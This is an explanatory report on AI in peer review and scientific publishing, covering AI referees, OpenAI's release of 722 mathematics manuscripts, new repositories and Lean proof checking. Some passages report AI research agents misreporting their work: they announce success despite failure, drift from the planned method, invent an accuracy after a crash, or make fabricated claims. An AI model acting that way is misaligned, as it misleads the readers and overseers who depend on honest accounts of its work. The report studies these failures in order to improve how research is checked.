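Authors, referees and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses and rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead in spotting technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The most common criticism in written comments was poor judgement of novelty and significance. Among referees and committee members, 49% said the AI review missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

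The trial showed that a conference can cheaply produce an AI review for every paper. But since every paper got one, there was no control group to test whether the reviews improved decisions. The survey answers may also be biased, because respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews were AI-written.

### AI-written reviews and the rules on them

Many referees already use AI outside any trial. The company Pangram ran its AI detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement in more than half. When Pangram ran the same detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

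Detectors disagree widely on how many reviews AI generated and how many it only refined. Of the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, *Sem-Detect* (2026) classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as human reviews refined by AI. Pangram's detector gave 24% and 32% for the same sample. The totals, 66% and 56%, are fairly close, so most reviews at ICLR probably involved AI.

Venues have no common rule on whether referees may use AI. ICLR lets them use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. NeurIPS banned the models from the core work of refereeing in 2025, according to Baumann and colleagues. In 2026, ICML let authors choose between referees who could use AI to understand papers and polish reviews and referees who could not use it at all. In about 1% of all reviews, it caught referees breaking a ban they had agreed to, and it rejected 497 submissions as a result.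 Baumann and colleagues consider such a ban impossible to enforce, but ICML's experience suggests that at least careless offenders can be caught.

Some venues now supply the AI themselves. ICML offered authors feedback from a system built on Google's Gemini before they submitted. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add reports from Refine.ink, a commercial tool, to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink found 57 of the 100 errors at about $50 a paper, while the best general model found 71 at 30 cents. But Refine.ink also found the most errors that no other system caught, so it may be worth the price as a second opinion.

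### Shared blind spots and the effect of wording

Editors ask several referees to review a paper because they notice different things. AI referees are more likely to repeat one another. Kim and colleagues found that two AI referees made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs they compared, against 3% for two human referees. Baumann and colleagues found that AI referees also reuse stock phrases. Claude's reviews included the phrase "how does the method handle" for almost 22% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

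Different models miss different errors. In Litvak's test, the general models together found 91 errors, 20 more than the best one alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. A journal would therefore do better to combine models from several companies than to run one model repeatedly, though it would probably get more false alarms.

AI referees may also favour AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three models scored AI-written papers above matched human-written papers. Human judges compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps and preferred the human-written paper in 57% of their judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. Those pairs were the most likely to contain scoring mistakes, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

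When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers without improving the research, AI referees' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. An honest author who uses AI to polish a paper could therefore benefit unintentionally. Some authors have deliberately tried to manipulate AI referees, which most conferences forbid.

These weaknesses matter most when similar models write the paper and the referee report, as can happen at venues run entirely by agents. The referee may then share the author's mistakes and favor its style. The best protection is a human referee or a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as running the code or opening the cited papers.

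## AI-written papers refereed by AI: the cost argument and the venues that have tried it

When one AI agent does the research and another referees it, writing a paper may be wasted effort, because the agents could exchange code and data directly. A paper makes more sense if people will read it. Several groups have set up a conference, preprint servers and a journal for AI-written work, so there is now some evidence on how well agents check one another.

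### The round trip through prose

Suppose an agent compares two ways of training a small language model. When it finishes, it has the code, the data, a log of every run and the attempts that failed. It then writes a ten-page paper that outlines the method, gives the final numbers and omits most of the rest.

A second agent that has to referee the study from the paper alone must guess the settings the text leaves out, rewrite the code and run it. If it gets a different result, it can't tell whether the first agent made a mistake or it guessed a setting wrong itself. This means paying for the programming twice, and also for turning the study into prose and then back into code. With the original code, the second agent would only have to repeat the computing, and with the logs it could check many results without running anything.

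The most serious omission from a paper can be the failed attempts. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless treatments, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that describes only that test looks convincing, but a referee who could see all 20 in the logs would demand much stronger evidence.

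Most builders of AI research systems share some of this material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that 83% release their code but only 38% release seeds and execution traces. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and an execution trace is a record of what the program did when it ran. According to the survey, only a record of the run can show whether an agent really produced a number or just wrote plausible code, because both can leave identical files.

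The computer scientist Martin Monperrus (2025) argues in *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers* that one AI system can write thousands of papers in the time a person takes to review one, so recruiting more volunteer reviewers won't help. He wants every paper to come with material that software can check continuously, such as runnable code in computer science or protein structure files in biology.

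### What an independent account adds

Rebuilding a study from its description is slow, but it also tests the study's result. If the first agent accidentally included the test answers in its model's training data, rerunning its code will reproduce the same inflated score. A second agent that writes its own code may avoid the mistake, especially if it runs on a different model from the first agent. Some of the work that seems wasted is therefore independent replication.

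Prose also commits the author to claims that others can check against the files. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes ReAgent, a system that checks agent-written papers by searching the code for the method described and rerunning experiments to verify the reported numbers. Another project it cites, MLReplicate, shows why such checks are needed. Experts reviewed ten agent-written manuscripts that an automated review system had accepted, and flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

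People have found some problems only by reading the text. OpenAI published ten AI-generated mathematical results in August 2026, with proofs in Lean. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that one proof reused an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it, and a Cambridge mathematician raised a similar complaint about another. The blog *The AI Architect*, which reports both complaints, cautions that they are unproven and notes that neither came from running a proof checker. Software may eventually find such cases too. In a benchmark described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), ten systems for judging novelty were fairly good at spotting copied or paraphrased claims, but less reliable when the earlier work was spread over several papers.

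The other argument for prose is that people want someone to answer for a result. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the staff who prepared the August manuscripts say they "take responsibility for their correctness", although the company's system generated the arguments. A person can't honestly vouch for something they don't understand, and understanding a long piece of research usually takes a readable account rather than a folder of logs.

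The cost argument is a convincing reason not to make prose the only record of a study, but a poor reason to stop writing papers. Storing a study's files alongside its text costs little, and comparing them can reveal errors in either. Keeping them together in one format also avoids most of the waste.

### A queue that grows every month

Most journals still rely on human referees, who can't speed up much. If a journal that can handle 100 papers a month starts to receive 156, matching the 56% rise in arXiv's mathematics submissions between January and August 2026, its queue grows by 56 papers a month. After a year, the backlog is 672 papers, and a new submission waits nearly seven months before anyone starts on it.

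Mathematics journals were already slow. Goldman quotes these median times to acceptance from the American Mathematical Society's 2025 backlog report. The last column adds the wait from the example.

| Journal | Reported median | With 6.7 more months |
|---|---|---|
| *Advances in Mathematics* | 12.2 months | 18.9 months |
| *Analysis & PDE* | 14.4 months | 21.1 months |
| *Algebra & Number Theory* | 16.4 months | 23.1 months |
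| *Annals of Applied Probability* | 17.0 months | 23.7 months |

The reported medians include the time authors spend on revisions, so they don't measure a queue. The last column also assumes that a journal does nothing about its backlog for a year, which is unlikely. Editors could keep the queue steady by rejecting 56 of every 156 papers, or 36%, without sending them to referees. But many rejected authors would try another journal, so the total workload would fall only when some of them gave up.

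A tool that cut the work on each paper by 36% would have the same effect without turning anyone away. An AI check before refereeing might save that much in mathematics, where finding errors takes much of a referee's time, but no trial has yet measured the saving.

The example may also understate the problem. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026), a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, expects arXiv to receive more than twice as many mathematics papers in January 2027 as in January 2026. He writes that he could now probably produce two papers a day on minor but useful questions in his field and still read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. If submissions to the imaginary journal doubled to 200 a month, 1,200 papers would be waiting after a year, and the newest would wait another year for a referee.

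### What it costs to produce and to check a result

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

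The nearest figure for the cost of checking is the $5 million that OpenAI pledged nine days later to help mathematicians assess AI results. Divided among 722 manuscripts, it comes to about $6,900 each. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) estimated that this would buy perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time.

OpenAI's $5 million pledge is part of a $15 million effort that the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and science, announced with OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) explains that the total combines money and resources, and that researchers will apply for support for workshops, conferences and other activities. OpenAI is not paying anyone $6,900 to read a manuscript. In its own announcement of the manuscripts, OpenAI had promised to fund workshops and conferences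 but gave no sum.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that checking costs 7 to 69 times as much as production. But OpenAI doesn't say whether its three-hour average includes failed attempts. Leech and colleagues note that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the 722 manuscripts cover only 372, since several manuscripts can address the same problem. If a failure costs as much as a success, the production cost of each success should also include nearly ten failures.

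| Cost | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for each problem with a result, successes only | $100 to $1,000 |
| Computing for each problem with a result, including failures | $1,100 to $10,800 |
| Expert reading, $5 million shared among 722 manuscripts | $6,900 |
| Expert reading, $5 million shared among 372 problems | $13,400 |

Checking still costs more per problem, but the difference nearly disappears at the top of the range. OpenAI said that each of its ten results from August had cost less than $2,000, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) raised the same issue, remarking that the company had not revealed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. None of these figures includes the cost of building the model.

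Expert time is a bigger obstacle than price. At seven days each, 722 manuscripts would take one mathematician 5,054 working days, or about 23 years, and each manuscript needs someone who knows its subject. A company can rent more computers within days, but training a specialist takes years. AI referees and Lean proofs can reduce the work of checking, but neither gives mathematicians an understanding of the result, which is a large part of what they want from reading a paper.

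In laboratory science, the imbalance is much larger. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as the cost of generating hypotheses approaches zero, the money and equipment needed to test them become the bottleneck. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs $2.6 billion, and note that the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years. They expect AI to speed up research much more in fields where a computer can verify the results.

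Journals have never paid for that kind of checking. A referee judges whether a trial was well designed and whether the conclusions follow from the data, but doesn't repeat the trial. This worked reasonably well while the cost of running trials limited the number of papers and faking a trial took some effort, but a language model can now invent a trial and describe it for almost nothing.

### Refereeing as a favour returned

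Referees work unpaid because other people referee their papers. Craven calls this reciprocity, and says he does slightly more than his share because editors seldom ask mathematicians who are just starting out to referee. If each paper needs two reports, someone who submits two papers a year owes about four reports a year.

AI authors break this arrangement because they submit papers but don't referee other people's. If OpenAI had sent its 722 manuscripts to journals, they would have needed 1,444 reports, and editors don't regard the model as a referee who could review other papers in return. Craven asks why AI output should go to journals at all. Human mathematicians need publications to get jobs, but OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and he thinks a press release does far more for the company than a journal article would.

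Craven also expects the pool of referees to shrink. Editors usually choose people they know or search for someone who has published on the subject. They won't ask someone they regard as an "LLM factory", even if that person's papers are worthwhile. If they don't realise that someone's papers are AI-written, they may choose a referee who isn't an expert. Recognised experts then receive even more requests.

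The argument applies less to people who use AI for part of their research. They can still referee, and AI may help them do it faster. A journal could require authors to write referee reports in proportion to the number of papers they submit, though an author who mass-produces papers would probably mass-produce the reports too.

Companies could instead compensate the community with money or computing. OpenAI has donated the computing for one conference's AI reviews, and the Simons programme will give the researchers it supports access to AI tools. Whether this compensates mathematicians depends on what they need. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which objected, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

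Some mathematicians are checking OpenAI's manuscripts anyway. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* that on 24 October Terence Tao announced a public repository where they can correct missing citations and unclear proofs. That suggests specialists will volunteer when the results interest them enough. They are much less likely to do so for hundreds of minor papers by strangers, which is what journals will mostly receive.

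### Agents4Science and the servers for AI-written papers

A venue with AI referees does not have to rely on unpaid human reviewers. The best-known attempt is Agents4Science. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe it as the first conference with AI agents as both primary authors and reviewers. The organisers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, kept people involved as co-authors and co-reviewers. The conference therefore tested a mixed system, in which people could rescue a project or overrule a poor review.

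*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how one team produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science. The team built six agents, each for a different stage of research from finding an idea to writing the paper, and gave them four ideas in machine learning. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating them, and the fourth became the accepted paper.

The agents tended to drift from the planned method when it proved difficult, and to announce success despite obvious failure. Both habits are dangerous when the referee sees only the paper, because a model can write well about a method it didn't follow and a success it didn't achieve. The agents ran on 2025 models, so their failure rate of three in four is weak evidence about current ones. The account is still valuable because most teams would have published the one success and never mentioned the three failures.

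Preprint servers for AI-written papers are easier to set up than conferences because they don't need referees. GenRxiv accepts research that AI "substantially generated or co-generated", and gives AI agents a plain-text guide to preparing a submission. Its authors must be people with an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. They must promise that they have checked the work for accuracy, but they don't have to say what the AI did.

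Monperrus wants the opposite policy on disclosure. His proposed server would record which AI system wrote each paper and which people, if any, guided or checked it. This would help a reader who knew that a particular system often invented results. GenRxiv's rule is simpler and makes a person responsible. arXiv's rule also makes a person responsible, but arXiv still had to introduce a ban for authors who hadn't checked their papers. GenRxiv's operators pay for it themselves and are still looking for volunteers to help review submissions, so they probably can't do much to enforce the promise.

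Other projects let agents use one another's work. AgentRxiv, which *The Agentic Scientist* also describes, is a shared preprint server where separate research agents build on earlier results. The University of Chicago runs a platform with the confusingly similar name Agent4Science, where agents discuss and criticise research while people configure and direct them. Such a system can be useful even if no person reads every paper on it, since its main readers are other agents.

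All these servers can distribute a paper and record its date, but arXiv already does both for free. They could take some of the load off arXiv if authors chose them for work done mostly by AI. An author who wants credit has little reason to do so, because posting a paper on a server known for AI-written work won't improve a committee's opinion of the paper.

### alphaXiv's society of agents

alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss arXiv papers, tried something closer to a whole scientific community. In its study *A Society of AI Scientists*, published in November 2026, agents carried out 936 studies and founded a journal of their own. Agents that reviewed the work caught more problems by rerunning code than by reading papers. But signals of quality, which would have told the agents whose work to trust, did not emerge unaided.

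Rerunning an experiment can reveal a failure that good prose hides. Suppose a program crashed and the agent writing the paper filled in a plausible accuracy of 84%. Language models are very good at writing consistent accounts, so a referee who only reads the paper will probably find the same believable number in the text and the table, and would have to run the program to discover the crash.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites another test, in which researchers inserted execution failures into studies. Automated checkers with access to the logs detected nearly all of these failures, but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code. In a separate project, an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of the papers. Such checks could therefore also be useful for research by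 people.

Rerunning a program can confirm that it produces a certain number, but not that the number answers the question. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Some studies take weeks of computing to rerun, and in laboratory work there may be no program to rerun.

The lack of quality signals is harder to explain, but two reasons seem likely. In human science, a journal's name signals quality partly because editors who accept bad papers damage their reputations, and researchers who recommend poor work lose standing with their colleagues. Agents have no careers to protect, and those built on the same model also tend to share its preferences and miss the same flaws, so praise from ten of them may be little more informative than praise from one.

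A journal's approval is also uninformative if its referees can't tell good work from bad. Suppose 20 of 100 studies are sound, and referees who only read the papers accept 18 of the sound ones and 48 of the others. Only 18 of the 66 accepted studies, or 27%, are sound, hardly better than the 20% expected from picking at random. If rerunning the code cuts the number of unsound studies accepted from 48 to 8, the sound share rises to 18 of 26, or 69%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better checking probably has to come before a useful reputation system.

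An agent can found a journal with very little effort, so a new journal's name alone is no evidence that its papers are good. The name could become a useful filter for other agents if the journal's referees always reran the code. Publishing there would help a person's career only if hiring committees chose to count it.

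## A case in mathematics: 722 AI-written manuscripts released outside the journals

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, rather than sending them to a journal or posting them on arXiv. Five days earlier, arXiv had limited each submitter to two new papers a month. At that rate, one person would have needed about 30 years to post them all there.

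### What OpenAI released

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post from 21 September, the model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The October release covered 372 problems, some of them with several manuscripts each. Leech and colleagues published these figures on 10 October:

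| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems the model tried | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
| Full solutions, by OpenAI's account | 63% of the 372 |
| Solutions in special cases only | 27% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Withdrawals | 3 |
| Repairs | 14 |

The model therefore got a result on about 9% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, possibly for a different set of problems.

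Some of the problems are easy to state. One is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours are enough, and one manuscript offers a proof that five are too few.

One of the most surprising results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unresolved in October. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. In a 199-page manuscript, the model proved that none lies within 1/8 of either edge, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who remarked that nobody had imagined proving this without proving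 the whole hypothesis. The result has a Lean proof.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*). The zeta result was one of two exceptions to the standard procedure, and a person edited its text for readability.

### Versions, withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI promised to keep every earlier version of a manuscript public and provided citation text for each paper. It records withdrawals and repairs in a public log. The folder names include dates, such as 30 September for the zeta result, but OpenAI assigned these itself, so the safer date for the public record is 6 October, when anyone could download the files.

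The log soon recorded errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and had also repaired 14 proofs by 10 October.

This was much faster than most journals manage, since publishers had acted on almost none of the medical papers with fabricated references. But the 17 corrections in four days cover only the errors people had found by then, and few specialists could have read a long manuscript closely in that time. People have probably found more errors since.

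The sign error also shows a risk in releasing so many related papers at once. Another manuscript, 62 pages long, contains the model's proof that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions, which is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and neither had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is wrong, a referee who checked only the 62 pages could find no errors and still approve a false proof.

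### What the advisory group had asked for

Before the release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. With its agreement, they decided to form an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine members include the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the members are unpaid and that nobody from OpenAI joins their discussions.

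AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The group first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest of the document sets out how companies should publish their results if they do it anyway.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Met? |
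|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Released results from a private model and defended further testing | No |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own, while looking for alternatives | No |
| Record all later changes | Promised to keep earlier versions public | Yes |
| Cite related ideas and write in the usual style | Released write-ups of uneven quality and promised to improve future ones | Partly |
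| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did this for ten results | Mostly not |
| Give the time and computing cost of each result | Published estimates of the computing used | Partly |
| Supply formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied them for 42% of results and promised more | Partly |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many it failed to solve | Gave the total number of attempts | Partly |
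| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised workshops, then pledged $5 million | Largely |

OpenAI came closest to meeting the requests that required only money or record-keeping. It rejected those that would have meant giving up control of the model or the repository. AGMAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" and warned that private models could create a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else.

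The missing prompts are hard to excuse. If nearly all the papers came from one prompt each, publishing the prompts would have taken little effort. A prompt might contain a hint or a whole strategy from a mathematician, so readers need it to judge how much the model did by itself. They can't find out by running the model, because OpenAI hasn't released it.

The number of failures matters less for proofs than for experiments, because a valid proof stays valid however many other problems the model failed to solve. Failures still matter for results without a Lean proof, because readers depend on whatever check OpenAI used to pick out the successes. If the model produced wrong proofs for 3,600 problems and the check missed 1% of them, about 36 wrong results would be included, nearly a tenth of the 372. The 1% is invented, but readers would need the real figure to know how far to trust an unformalised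 manuscript.

### Hexagon

Hexagon is a new repository for mathematics, theoretical computer science and a few neighbouring fields. It comes much closer than GitHub to what AGMAI requested. It accepts original research and expository texts, and uses the same subject codes as arXiv. Like arXiv, it does not referee papers, but software screens every deposit and, while the site is in beta testing, a human moderator also looks at each one before it appears. Hexagon warns readers that acceptance "is not a judgment of correctness, quality, or novelty".

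Its main innovation is a pair of labels on each work, one for who wrote the text and one for how much of the mathematics a person understands. These are separate questions, since a mathematician might understand every step of a proof that a model wrote up, or write up in their own words an argument they can't follow.

A four-page paper from 10 November shows how the system works. Its contributor filed it under algebraic topology. After passing the software and moderator checks, it appeared as hexagon:2611.00228v1, where 2611 means November 2026, 00228 is the paper's number and v1 is the first version. The public entry has an abstract, a link to the PDF and the labels "Primarily human-written text" and "Human understanding: all parts".

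According to the abstract, the paper proves that the continuous interval from 0 to 1 "is precisely discretized to an infinite set of boundary points". This is not a standard mathematical statement, and the abstract doesn't define it. A topologist would have to read the full paper to find out whether it contains a theorem. The labels don't help, because they describe where a paper came from rather than how good it is. They are also presumably self-reported, since a brief screening could hardly establish how much of a proof the contributor understands.

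The next entry on the page is easier to assess. It concerns a 2007 conjecture about recolouring a network one point at a time without ever giving linked points the same colour. According to the abstract, the best earlier bound on the number of steps for four colours grows with the cube of the number of points *n*. For one class of networks, the manuscript lowers the bound to 2*n*(*n* + 1), or 20,200 steps for 100 points. A specialist can tell from the abstract what is new and where to start checking. That helps a lot on a site without referees, where readers have to decide for themselves which manuscripts to read.

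Hexagon's numbering is the only clue to how many people use it. The numbers had reached 260 by 10 November, which is at most 26 deposits a day if they restart each month. arXiv's mathematics section received about 200 a day in August. Fewer works than deposits have probably appeared on Hexagon. Number 228 was above number 260 in the list of newest works, which suggests that Hexagon assigns numbers on arrival and some deposits then wait for the moderator.

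Hexagon can manage a human check at this scale. If it attracted even half of arXiv's mathematics papers, it would need about four times as much moderator time and would face the problem that led arXiv to impose its limit.

### MathHelm and the catalogues

MathHelm (2026) is a non-profit forum for discussing AI-written papers after they become public. Its founders introduced it on 13 November in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Xinyi Yuan of Peking University chairs its scientific committee, whose seven members work in China, the United States and Spain.

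MathHelm's founders write that they found the October collection intimidating. They could not quickly assess most of the arguments alone, hesitated to comment before they felt sure of their judgement, and sometimes didn't know whom to ask. MathHelm collects useful remarks that were already appearing online but were scattered and easy to miss.

The founders invite researchers to register under their real names and comment on a paper's correctness, readability, originality or main ideas. Researchers can also upload notes as a PDF. Nobody has to judge a whole paper, and the founders welcome an explanation of a single step or a pointer to a missing reference. They say that mathematicians "have no obligation to check AI-generated papers". They also forbid any organisation to train AI models on the discussions, although a breach would be hard to detect.

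This suits long proofs well. A journal normally needs two or three people who will each review a whole manuscript, while a forum can use an hour's help from someone who knows one technique. Hardly anyone may comment on a minor paper, though, and a lack of comments may mean only that nobody has read it, not that it is correct. Real names should make comments more trustworthy, but they might discourage some of the hesitant people the founders had in mind.

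arXiv's users have long resisted comments on papers. They could judge most papers by their authors, or ask them questions directly. An AI-written manuscript often has no author to ask, so mathematicians may have more use for a forum now.

Others helped readers navigate the collection. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts 188 of the papers into 103 groups, mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics. It marks the groups that have Lean proofs and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the other results "could have issues". It covers the repository as of 7 October, the day after the release. Subject lists like this take little effort to make, and they provide some of the filtering that readers once got from a specialist journal's table of contents.

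### The argument over the release

Many mathematicians were sure that the release was a major advance. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed responses, Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable". Xiaolei Wu looked at the list for group theory and recognised nearly all the major open problems in the field. Roman Sauer found that solutions to two very different problems used a favourite trick from two recent papers, one of them Sauer's own, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

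These responses came within three days of the release, so they mostly reflect the importance of the problems. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, had not yet looked at any proof in detail and expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months.

The Association for Human Mathematics denies that the release advanced mathematics. In a statement the next day, AHM (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It complained that the company had used AGMAI's advice to justify the release while ignoring the group's first request. OpenAI did ignore that request.

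By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom used no AI in their research, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). About a third had not given up AI altogether, so the objection can't be only to using it as a tool.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied that the association speaks for its members and not for all mathematicians. He mocked its remark that nobody had asked for the work, and imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician whom Hardy championed. The comparison also partly supports the association, because other mathematicians spent decades proving and explaining formulas Ramanujan had written down.

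Despite their disagreement, Aaronson and the association both want human understanding to remain central, and Aaronson wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. He expects the ideas in the 372 solutions to lead to many kinds of new work once the relevant specialists understand them. The association says that publishing results before then is not progress. András Juhász of the University of Oxford takes a position close to Aaronson's in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but thinks it would be wrong to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

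The association goes too far in denying any advance. Mathematicians can build on a correct theorem before they fully understand its proof, and Leech and colleagues point to a later preprint that already follows up the zeta result. The association's case against how OpenAI published is stronger. Wilton similarly objects that OpenAI named no authors, bypassed the journals and gave the community no time to prepare. Submitting the manuscripts to journals would not have solved the problem, because the journals could hardly have found enough referees. OpenAI could have met most of these objections by releasing manuscripts on a few problems at a time and naming someone to answer questions about each.

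### Keeping raw output apart from digested papers

AGMAI recommends a practical way to do this. A mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the company should deposit it in a repository with its prompts, costs and formal proofs. The company should also pay for the work of understanding it, but let existing non-profit institutions choose the projects.

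This would protect journal referees from a flood of raw output, and a journal article would still have someone who could explain it. A raw result could move to a journal once a mathematician had worked through the proof and written an account others could follow. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the collection of responses, expects this work to take a while and thinks human understanding must remain the goal.

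Journals might not want the resulting papers, because they mostly publish new theorems, and a clear explanation of a theorem that a model has already proved doesn't contain one. Thirty-two mathematicians addressed part of this problem at a Harvard summit later in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the community build connected, curated repositories and make room in publishing for exposition, databases and interactive work. It also recommends that universities change what they reward. Without that change, few young mathematicians could spend a year explaining a machine's proof without hurting their careers.

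The dividing line would also be hard to enforce. A person can claim to understand a proof after reading a chatbot's summary, and an editor may not find out until a referee asks a difficult question. Many results will have some parts that people understand and others that only Lean has checked. Hexagon's labels handle this better than a strict division because they allow for partial understanding, but they rely even more on contributors' honesty.

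### Which functions the new sites perform

GitHub and Hexagon both disseminate papers well. Both also register results, but Hexagon's record is more convincing because an outside repository has no stake in whether OpenAI or a rival was first, whereas the owner of a GitHub repository can rewrite or delete its history. For the same reason, Hexagon is better placed to keep papers available for decades, if it can raise enough money to operate that long.

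| Function | OpenAI's GitHub repository | Hexagon | MathHelm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissemination | Yes | Yes | Only of comments and notes |
| Registration | Yes, under OpenAI's control | Yes | No |
| Validation | Lean proofs for some results | No | Partial and voluntary |
| Filtration | Groups results by problem | Subjects, labels and saved searches | Through readers' comments |
| Designation | No | No | No |

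Lean checks the logic of only 42% of the October results. The rest depend on OpenAI's own checks and on whoever decides to read them. MathHelm could become a good way to validate important papers, since those attract readers, but it can't ensure that anyone checks the others. Making sure that papers get checked is an editor's most useful job, and the one that gets hardest as the number of papers grows.

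The sites have made more progress with filtering papers. A Hexagon user can save a search as their default view of new papers, and a MathHelm user can see what colleagues chose to discuss. Neither feature is much help to someone outside the field who wants to know which ten of the 372 results matter most.

None of the sites offers designation, and Hexagon explicitly declines to. This matters little to OpenAI, but a mathematician who spends six months finding the gap in one of its proofs and posts the correction on MathHelm still has nothing that most hiring committees are used to counting.

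## Computer-checked proof as a form of publication

The new repositories have no dependable way to validate what people post on them. For formal proofs, a computer can do the checking, without waiting for a volunteer to find time to read them. In November 2026, Lean users certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, without a journal's help and before anyone had a readable account of the argument.

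### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines a number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. The statement is that if *m* and *n* are even, so is *m* + *n*. The proof has three steps:

1. Since *m* and *n* are even, there are numbers *a* and *b* with *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*.
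2. Choose *a* + *b* as the number that will show *m* + *n* to be even.
3. Use the rules of addition to show that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*).

A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the earlier steps and theorems already proved. If the author had chosen *a* in step 2, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

A person still has to check that the definition of "even" is right. If the author had typed *n* = *k* by mistake, every number would count as even, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a subtler example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural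 number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it.

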